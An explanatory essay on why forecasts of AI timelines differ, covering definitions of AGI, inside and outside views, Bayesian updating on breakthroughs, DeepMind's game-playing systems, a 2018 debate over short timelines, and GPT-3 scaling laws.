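# Why forecasters disagree about short AI timelines

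## What is forecast, and how a new result should change a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Such forecasts differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists leaders of AI laboratories among those who expect human-level AI within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for human-level AI was 2047.

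Much of the dispute concerns particular events. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat a world-class professional at the board game Go, and in 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model that wrote passable prose on many subjects. Some observers concluded that machines able to do most human work were close. Others agreed on the facts but thought they showed little about general intelligence. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because people are predicting different things. The rest is about how much a given result should change a forecast, and probability theory sets some firm limits on that.

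### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary in strictness. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses a stricter standard, "top-expert-dominating AI", which must beat the best human experts at virtually every task.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Later forecasters have often quantified this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

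A capable AI system can exist long before it has large effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; people use it in everyday products and workflows; and it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may be shorter for AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

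Wording can change a forecast even when two questions seem to ask for nearly the same thing. The 2023 survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. Definitions do not explain the whole dispute, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

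People with "short timelines" think AGI or transformative AI has a substantial chance of arriving within about ten years of the date of the forecast. They may still think AGI will probably take longer, a distinction that is easy to miss in a debate. In *Do Confident Short Timelines Make Sense?*, for example, the more doubtful participant argued only that AGI is not *extremely* likely in under ten years, which many people with short timelines could accept.

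### A date stands for a spread of dates

A single year such as 2047 is shorthand for a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might arrive, including some probability that it never does. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. Two forecasters with the same median can assign very different probabilities to the years before it.

Two forecasters in 2026 can share a median of 2046 for the arrival of AGI and still disagree about how likely it is by 2031. The first thinks that AGI, if it has not yet arrived, has the same chance of arriving each year. That chance is about 3.4%, which adds up to 16% by 2031. The second has a bell curve centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of eight years, which gives only 3% by 2031. The first also sees a one in four chance that AGI will still not have arrived by 2066, while the second almost rules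 it out. A government deciding what to do in the next five years would get very different advice from these two forecasters.

Careful forecasters give probabilities by date and name their conditions. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, called the same milestone likely in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development down by much (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

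### Inside and outside views

The usual names for two ways of arriving at such numbers come from the psychology of planning. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a curriculum on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year in, he asked everyone to write down how long the team would need to complete a draft. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated his own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

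The expert already knew the statistics, but nobody, himself included, had thought to use them. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe this as a general tendency: people treat the problem in front of them as unique, neglect the record of similar cases, and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case. To take the outside view, a forecaster sets those details aside and asks how often, or how fast, similar things have happened before. The similar cases are called the reference class, and the frequency of an outcome among them is the base rate. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, presents the outside view as a practical tool for planners, called reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association had by then endorsed it as an addition to traditional methods.

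Forecasters can't look up how earlier arrivals of AGI turned out, the way planners can with earlier railways or curricula. Kokotajlo begins the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) with a remark he had heard, that since no one has ever seen an AGI "takeoff" (a rapid rise in ability that some expect around the arrival of AGI), any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would need a record of many past takeoffs to be effective.

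Kokotajlo's larger complaint is about the phrase "outside view" itself. From memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people meant by it: using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to the opinion of a large group, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting any idea that sounds like science fiction. His rough guess was that only 20% of uses involved a reference class. He put one well-known model of AI timelines, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He accepts all these methods in their place, but objects that sharing a name with reference class forecasting gives the others its good reputation, so that a person who merely finds AGI implausible can claim the authority of a tested technique. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

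One reader replied that misuse is a poor reason to abolish a useful distinction, which seems fair. But the complaint is still a good reason to ask for detail, because a claim that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" carries little weight until the speaker names the reference class and the base rate.

Neither the inside view nor the outside view by itself implies a short or a long timeline. Kahneman and Lovallo found that people who take the inside view of their own projects are too optimistic. That finding does not necessarily carry over to outsiders who forecast AGI from the details of AI systems, since they may see obstacles as easily as progress. Kokotajlo's examples of inside views include both the thought that language data hold enough structure for a model to learn general intelligence from them and the thought that today's designs would still fall short of the most dangerous abilities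 after a trillionfold scaling-up. An outside-view forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Treating AGI as one more ambitious technology gives a different answer from treating it as the arrival of a new intelligent species, and the second comparison has so few precedents that it is closer to an analogy than to a reference class.

### What a breakthrough is worth

Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and that some particular breakthrough may or may not happen this year. The 10% is the prior, the probability before the news. To revise it the forecaster needs two more numbers: how probable the breakthrough is if AGI is less than ten years away, and how probable it is if AGI is further off or never comes. Let these be 0.8 and 0.2. If the breakthrough happens, Bayes' theorem gives

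(0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The top line is the probability that timelines are short and the breakthrough happens. The bottom line is the whole probability of the breakthrough, whether timelines are short or long. If the year passes without it, the forecaster uses the chances of its failing to happen:

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 3%.

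The likelihood ratio, here 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4, determines how much the odds change. A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31% again.

A sceptic might start from the same 10% and agree that the breakthrough has probability 0.8 if AGI is near, but give it probability 0.73 if AGI is far away. The ratio of the two probabilities then falls to about 1.1, so the news barely changes the sceptic's forecast.

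| | Impressed forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the breakthrough if AGI is within ten years | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Probability of the breakthrough otherwise | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.1 |
| Chance of AGI within ten years, before the news | 10% | 10% |
| After the breakthrough | 31% | 11% |
| After a year without it | 3% | 8% |

These two people can agree on every fact about the breakthrough, and both can find it impressive. They disagree about how often results like this one would occur in a world where AGI is still far off.

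A forecaster can have good reasons for a ratio close to 1. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2017) replies to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and the risks of AI, who had accused prominent researchers of calling AGI distant without a model to support the claim. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the essay, but points out that a person may think AGI is still a great deal of machine learning progress away, or that it needs a different kind of thinking altogether. Such a person would take a win at Go or poker mainly as evidence that well-defined games with compact positions are easier than people had supposed. The ratio is also close to 1 when a result continues an old trend, because such a result is likely whether AGI is near or far. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating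 how big a jump AlphaGo had been.

A reader of Mowshowitz's essay objected that "the problem was easier than we thought" can explain away any achievement. This is a strong objection to someone who gives that explanation after every success, but a much weaker one to someone who says beforehand which results would carry a high ratio, because that person has named something that would change their mind.

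Two breakthroughs with a ratio of 4 each would raise the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%, but only if the first did not make the second easier to predict. When the same technique produces both, the second may have been nearly certain after the first, whether AGI was near or far. Its ratio is then close to 1, and using 4 again would count the same evidence twice.

### Expected evidence must balance

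Before the year begins, the impressed forecaster gives the breakthrough a 26% chance of happening, which would raise the forecast by about 21 percentage points, and a 74% chance of not happening, which would lower it by about 7. Weighted by their probabilities, the rise and the fall are each about 5.4 points, so the expected change in the forecast is zero.

This holds for any choice of numbers. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) Yudkowsky derives it in one line. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

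P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The prior is the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is. If one of them is above the prior, the other has to be below it. A forecaster who would shorten a forecast after a breakthrough must therefore lengthen it when none comes. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trial described by the priest Friedrich Spee in 1631, in which both fear and the absence of fear were taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt.

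The rule also applies to sceptics. Somebody who dismisses a breakthrough because it was expected anyway cannot then treat a quiet year as strong evidence that AGI is distant. In the table, the sceptic's forecast rises by less than 1 point if the breakthrough happens and falls by more than 2 if it doesn't, but only because the sceptic gave the breakthrough a 74% probability.

How much a forecaster should lengthen a timeline when an event fails to happen depends on how likely the event was. Scott Alexander gives an example from the war in Ukraine in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Under one theory, each new shipment of Western weapons has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, while under another it has none. Someone who starts with even odds between the theories and sees three shipments pass without a strike should lower the probability of the first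 only from 50% to 48.5%. If large breakthroughs are rare even when AGI is near, a year without one should likewise shift a forecast only a little.

Alexander also argues, in *Against Learning from Dramatic Events* (2024), that when an event does occur, it should hardly change the beliefs of someone who had already allowed for such events at about the right frequency. In *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that many people become much more worried about AI each time a model such as GPT-4 comes out. He grants that this makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so much so soon, but if they had, they should have become more worried before the release.

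The rule allows several revisions in a row in the same direction, since a forecaster can be surprised that way more than once. But anyone who expects to hold shorter timelines next year should shorten them now. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Isshiki (2026), in the Japanese article *Will AGI Come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?*, reports that the group's December 2025 model moved its representative dates about four years later, and attributes this to new allowances for limits on power, chips and data centres. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's personal median for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, moved from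 late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added new kinds of evidence in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but their forecasts hardly changed.

The November revision was much larger and followed a bigger surprise. The evaluation organisation METR had estimated how fast one leading company was now making progress, and Lifland and colleagues took the estimate to mean that AI was speeding up that progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of under 4% in even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts. A result that improbable under a model is also evidence against the model, so they began looking for what was wrong with theirs.

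## Game-playing systems: AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI breakthroughs people argued over were mostly in games. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built a program that beat one of the world's best Go players, then programs that became even stronger without studying any human games, and then one that could beat nearly everyone at the video game StarCraft II. Some observers greatly shortened their timelines in these years, while others saw only impressive results in games. Knowing where each program's skill came from helps in judging between these two views.

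### AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which creates far too many continuations for a computer to examine them all. Chess programs handled a milder form of this problem by looking some moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with rules that experts had refined over decades, but nobody had found scoring rules that worked well enough for Go.

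Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, replaced such rules with two neural networks. The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The team first trained it to imitate people, using 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. It predicted the human's move in 57% of new positions, against 44% for the best earlier system. A copy then played against older versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, because a network trained on whole human games had memorised their outcomes.

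During a match, AlphaGo used both networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. At each step of a simulation the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. A move with a high P gets a large bonus at first. After nine visits the bonus is a tenth of its original size, and the search keeps returning to the move only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. After all the simulations, it plays the move that it visited most often.

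In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to nil. It was the first program to beat a professional at the full game without a handicap, and Silver and colleagues noted that people had expected this to take at least another decade. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

### Learning without human games

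AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues presented in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* in 2017, started from random play. It had a single network, which gave both move probabilities, p, and a prediction of the winner, v. In every position of a self-play game, a tree search used the network to look ahead and produced a new set of move probabilities, π, usually much better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

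(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, so the first part is the error in predicting the winner. The second part is smallest when p matches π. The network thus learned to guess at once what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to work out. Better guesses made the next search stronger, which gave the network something better to imitate.

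After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days, it beat that version 100–0 in a match. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. A larger version trained for 40 days won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which drew on human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

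The program rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to prefer some that people had never known. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in its training. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

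Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess. The resulting algorithm, AlphaZero, omitted the features that suited only Go, such as treating a rotated board as equivalent to the original, and used almost identical settings for all three games. It played 100 games against a leading program in each.

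| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating practice games, so the hours are a poor measure of the computation involved. Similar caution applies to Silver's remark about AlphaGo Zero, in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, that algorithms matter much more than data and computation. The magazine contrasted the program's four processors with its predecessor's 48, but those chips ran the finished programs in matches, and producing millions of training games takes much more computation.

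### Why some people shortened their timelines

AlphaGo's success came surprisingly early, and anyone who had expected computers to need another ten years at Go had reason to doubt their sense of how fast the field was moving. AlphaZero was also somewhat more general than earlier strong game programs, which had always been specialised. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits it as the first to show that a program could be both general and strong.

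AlphaGo Zero's success without human games perhaps made the deepest impression. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that the program "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become", because a system that only imitates experts may never get far beyond them. Some forecasts changed a great deal in this period. *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)* describes its writer's shift from expecting AGI in 25 to 100 years, in 2016, to finding ten years plausible and thirty quite likely in 2018.

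Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017, a few days before the news of AlphaGo Zero. He starts with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. People who were alone usually reported it, but people in groups often sat still because each took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm lets people react without looking foolish, and he expects no equivalent for AGI. He thinks that however impressive the results become, respected researchers will still be able to call AGI decades away, because they judge by how hard things are with their current tools. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they achieved it two years later. Yudkowsky concludes that a lack of general alarm is no evidence that AGI is far away, though he says explicitly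 that this does not show it is close.

Yudkowsky did count AlphaGo Zero as evidence on a slightly different question, whether a single AI project might one day improve extremely fast. He had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought it unlikely because ability depends on a large stock of accumulated knowledge and specialised parts, which no single project can quickly assemble. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, used a simpler design than its predecessor, and become stronger.

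Hanson answered in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit regression lines far better than people, but no collection of such tools had come close to general intelligence. He considered AlphaGo Zero a welcome addition. He argued that nobody yet knew how many more tools AGI would need, and that success at one game was little evidence of the number.

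This reply seems right about Go alone. If AGI needs many tools that nobody has yet invented, somebody will still invent a good one now and then, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The reply weakens as a single tool can handle more kinds of task, though AlphaZero added only two more board games.

### What board games leave out

AlphaGo Zero's learning method relied on several convenient features of Go. The rules are fixed and known, so the search could calculate exactly what position would follow any move. Both players see the whole board. Every game ends with a winner, which supplies z. A computer can also play games quickly, so the program could play millions of them. Somebody learning to run a company or a laboratory has none of these advantages.

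In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It learned its own model of what mattered for choosing a move. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, but it still needed a score to maximize and a great deal of practice.

The jump in Go was also less sudden than the headlines suggested. Go programs had begun using tree search in 2006 and had reached a strong amateur level with it, and other groups had already trained networks to predict expert moves. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, found that programs had taken decades to improve from beginner level to better than the best professionals. A forecaster who had followed that progress would have been less surprised in 2016 than one who knew only that computers still lost to the best professionals. Some surprise was still warranted,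 because AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against the best existing programs.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II lacks some of the features that make board games easier for AI systems. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies of up to hundreds of units in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019).

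Self-play from a random start does badly in StarCraft II. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games if it clumsily tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version trained this way beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. In the final version, imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players. Later training also penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game.

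Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data mattered in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. The full method reached a rating of 1,540. Without human data the rating was 149, well below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" opponent. AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human knowledge, but two years later the same laboratory still needed it for StarCraft.

After the imitation stage, AlphaStar's agents trained by playing one another in a league. A program that practises only against itself may keep cycling through strategies, learning one that beats its last but loses to the one before. AlphaStar's main agents, one for each of the game's three races, instead played a mixture of past and present opponents, with more games against those that beat them most. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The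 twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's chips, and the league grew to almost 900 players. Their training amounted to around 60,000 years of play, by one estimate.

In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, a preliminary version of AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, then lost a live game to one of them. Players complained that it won by controlling units faster and more precisely than any person could. In *The Unexpected Difficulty of Comparing AlphaStar to Humans* (2019), Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts thought the complaint mostly correct, but found it hard to establish how much speed had decided the games. For example, average actions per minute can hide short bursts of speed, and many of a human's clicks accomplish nothing.

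For the final version, DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions more strictly, keeping its peak rate well below that of human players, and made it move a camera around the map as people do. A professional player approved the conditions. In tests, a lower limit weakened AlphaStar. A higher limit also weakened it, which surprised the team, possibly because its training then went into fine control rather than strategy. Playing anonymously online, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races and a rating above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced this as the first time an AI had reached the top league of a widely popular esport "without any game restrictions". Some players still objected that limiting actions doesn't remove a machine's other physical advantages, since it never misclicks or overlooks something on the screen.

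An objection more important for timelines came within days from a critic who had followed the game for years. He accepted AlphaStar as a real advance in reinforcement learning, because learning anything useful among so many possible actions was hard, but he denied that it was progress towards AGI. In his view, the program executed a few well-practised plans superbly but adapted little to its opponent, because nothing in it represented the thought "if I do this, they could do that". In one game, it trapped its new units behind its own factories. Lifting the factories out of the way was a basic ability of the race it was playing, but it destroyed one and immediately started to rebuild it in the same place. The critic thought known methods could only imitate causal reasoning, by slowly weeding out losing strategies, and that this would take an infeasible amount of computation in a larger world.

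Paul Christiano disagreed. He saw causal reasoning as one more kind of computation that training could eventually find, and pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's network plays well even without search. The ratings support this. With the network alone, AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo system that beat Fan Hui, and it must have met many positions that had not come up in training. Christiano also thought AlphaStar's network, with about 80 million adjustable parameters, was simply small. He guessed that a network trained by existing methods would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters to compete with a human.

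Later games supported both sides. The critic had suspected DeepMind of giving up on beating the very best players, but withdrew the charge when a newer AlphaStar won four games out of five against the 2018 world champion. Another player at the same event won seven games out of ten against it and seemed to have worked out its habits by the end. That fits a warning from Vinyals and colleagues that their anonymous online games did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against repeated attempts to exploit it. AlphaStar's strategies also influenced human players less than AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences did. It tended to build extra workers in case some were lost to raids, and according to one follower of the Korean professional league, nobody there copied this in about a thousand games over the next two years.

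The trapped units are good evidence that AlphaStar did not understand its buildings the way a human player does, but weaker evidence about the method, because too small a network or too little practice could cause the same blunder. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to train much larger networks and see whether the blunders stopped.

### The case for 1 to 2%

Tobias Baumann, who writes about long-term risks, published *Thoughts on short timelines* in late 2018, more than two years after Lee Sedol's defeat and before AlphaStar. He argued against the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, defining AGI as the ability to do any intellectual task a human can.

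Baumann's simplest argument was that if AGI were so close, there should be ground-breaking results "all the time". By this he meant serious steps towards general intelligence rather than just good papers. His example was a system that could play many board or video games well after training on only one. Some people considered AlphaGo and AlphaZero to be such steps, but Baumann found AlphaGo less exceptional than they did and had seen nothing comparable since.

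Quiet years can justify a downward revision, as in the earlier updating example, but it is debatable how quiet these years were. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both came out more than a year after the Lee match, and he could discount them only by treating the whole series as one event.

Baumann acknowledged that progress might be slow for now and speed up later, which would weaken his argument because a lull would then mean little. He doubted this would happen, partly because AI could hardly accelerate its own development much until it was already highly intelligent. He also argued that technologies that attract serious investment tend to improve steadily, as the top speed of cars and the power of computers did. AI Impacts had found a few jumps, including the jet-powered land speed records, but he thought even those records were too small a jump to be a useful parallel. A sudden leap is even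 less likely if intelligence consists of many separate skills, since they would all have to leap together. More money might help, but AI was already fashionable, talented researchers were scarce, and some people were predicting a slump in interest.

The car and computer examples support less than he wanted. They are evidence against a sudden jump, but smooth progress can still be fast. Computing power grew smoothly while doubling every couple of years. Whether steady progress reaches AGI in ten years depends on its rate and on the distance left, and the examples give no evidence about either.

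Baumann next criticized people who gave AGI a 10% chance within the decade because they felt too ignorant to go lower. By the same reasoning, he wrote, they would have to give 10% each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the financial system. If AGI and these three events are independent, the chance that at least one of the four happens within the decade is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With twenty such events, it is 88%. Since most decades pass without anything so extreme, a forecaster who is ignorant about such events should give each one much less than 10%.

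This is a sound objection to using 10% as a default, but it doesn't establish what the figure for AGI should be. Baumann thought the pace of AI research, the general history of technology and what is known about how hard intelligence is provided enough evidence to do better than a default anyway.

He trusted expert opinion less. Machine learning researchers gave short timelines some probability in surveys, but the ones he met mostly dismissed them. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, took short timelines more seriously, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to spend years thinking about it. Investors, who lose money when they are wrong, did not seem to expect AGI soon. He put the probability of AGI within ten years at 1 to 2% at most, and asked readers what he was missing.

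### The replies

Readers responded to *Thoughts on short timelines* on his blog and on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he had also posted it. One forum reader thought the essay's comparisons were badly chosen, since there is plenty of relevant data on war and financial crises. He thought 10% sounded about right for nanotechnology, which has little such data. He also saw it as a sign of unusual uncertainty about AGI that AI researchers' forecasts depend on how a survey is worded. Another reader questioned the evidence from markets, arguing that they predict badly beyond a few years.

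A third reader doubted that anyone could tell fast progress from slow. He borrowed a comparison from Christiano, in which each tenfold increase in a brain's computing power takes evolution roughly one step from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and then humans. The change from insect to lizard looks trivial to people, while the change from primate to human looks enormous. If AI is following a similar path, several years of seemingly minor results could cover much of the distance to human intelligence.

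A reader also complained that Baumann had argued against the wrong claim. One of the pieces he was responding to had given AGI at least a 10% chance within twenty years, and the reader suggested that 1 to 2% in ten years might correspond to 5 to 10% in twenty, which would put the two sides closer than they looked. A constant chance per year would give only 2 to 4% in twenty years, so the reader must have expected AGI to be several times as likely to arrive in the second decade as in the first.

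In the longest exchange, on the blog, a reader named Matthew gave AGI at least a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, defining it as a single system at roughly human level or better on nearly all precisely specified cognitive tasks. He argued that evolution must have built intelligence gradually, so no special ingredient was likely to be missing. He also argued that more computation had reliably improved performance, often with decades-old ideas. He proposed bets on nearer events, including that within a decade AI would do high school mathematics and write news articles that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's.

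Another reader, Brian, thought he might well lose those bets without changing his mind. He suspected that the hard part of AGI was combining many separate skills, as a corporate executive does, and that a list of narrow tests would miss this. He thought DeepMind's systems mostly won by trying enormous numbers of things, and said he would be impressed by an AI that learned Atari games in about as many attempts as a person needs.

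Seven months later, Matthew said he had changed his mind. He said he had been new to the field and had given too much weight to whatever he had just heard about. He had since seen many benchmarks rise steadily over the years, and he now thought AGI was probably at least 30 years away. He also agreed with Baumann's main argument, that if timelines were short, the breakthroughs would be obvious. He still found one argument for short timelines fairly strong. Neural networks were growing very quickly, and by his rough calculation a project with several billion dollars could train one with hundreds of trillions of parameters, comparable to the number of connections in a human brain.

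### How the argument has held up

Baumann was right about the systems of his time, by the marker he chose. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the network that had learned chess could not play shogi. They used the same method for each game, but training started again from random play. MuZero also learned each of its games separately.

Brian's marker was reached sooner, in 2021, when Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. It outscored human testers on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play at each, roughly as much practice as the testers had. Matthew's predictions about news articles and school mathematics also came true well within the decade.

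In 2020, GPT-3 showed transfer between domains in a way Baumann had not mentioned. It had learned only to predict text, yet it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic without separate training for each. One can object that its training text contained examples of all these tasks, so this was not quite the transfer he meant. Still, anyone who had made transfer their test in 2018 should have shortened their timelines at least somewhat in 2020. The slump in interest never came, and investment grew far beyond anything he had thought likely.

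His ten-year period ends in late 2028. If AGI has not arrived by then, that will be only weak evidence for his 2% estimate over the 10% he was arguing against, because the two forecasts gave that outcome probabilities of 98% and 90%, a likelihood ratio of 1.09. If AGI has arrived, the ratio will be 5 to 1 in favour of the 10% estimate. Until then, most of the evidence about his estimate has to be the intermediate kind he asked for, and since 2020 most of that has come from language models.

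## GPT-3 and the argument from scaling

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the actual next token in the training text gets a higher probability. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and predicts again.

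OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design was close to that of GPT-2 from the year before, but it had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, training it took only about twice the estimated computation for AlphaGo Zero.

The main novelty of GPT-3 was that people could give it a task by writing a few examples in the prompt. To get a capital city, a user could write out the question and the right answer for France, Spain and Lithuania, add the same question about Brazil, and let the model continue. The examples were only part of the text GPT-3 was continuing and did not change its parameters. OpenAI called this few-shot learning. With such prompts, GPT-3 could translate, do simple sums, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from an American college entrance test. In six small tests, OpenAI gave GPT-3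 the definition of a made-up word, such as "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), and GPT-3 used the word properly in a sentence every time.

### Scaling laws

A few months earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published scaling laws for language models. These are fitted formulas that link a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For the GPT-3 family the formula for compute is

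L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

with C in petaflop/s-days. One of these is a thousand trillion operations per second, kept up for a day. GPT-3's training took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. That corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.73), or 18%, for the correct token. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), or 0.895, which is a cut of between 10 and 11%.

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Predicted loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
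|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 18% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.39 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1.24 | 29% |

The returns are small, since by this formula halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute. But they had been very regular, and GPT-3's loss matched the trend from much smaller models.

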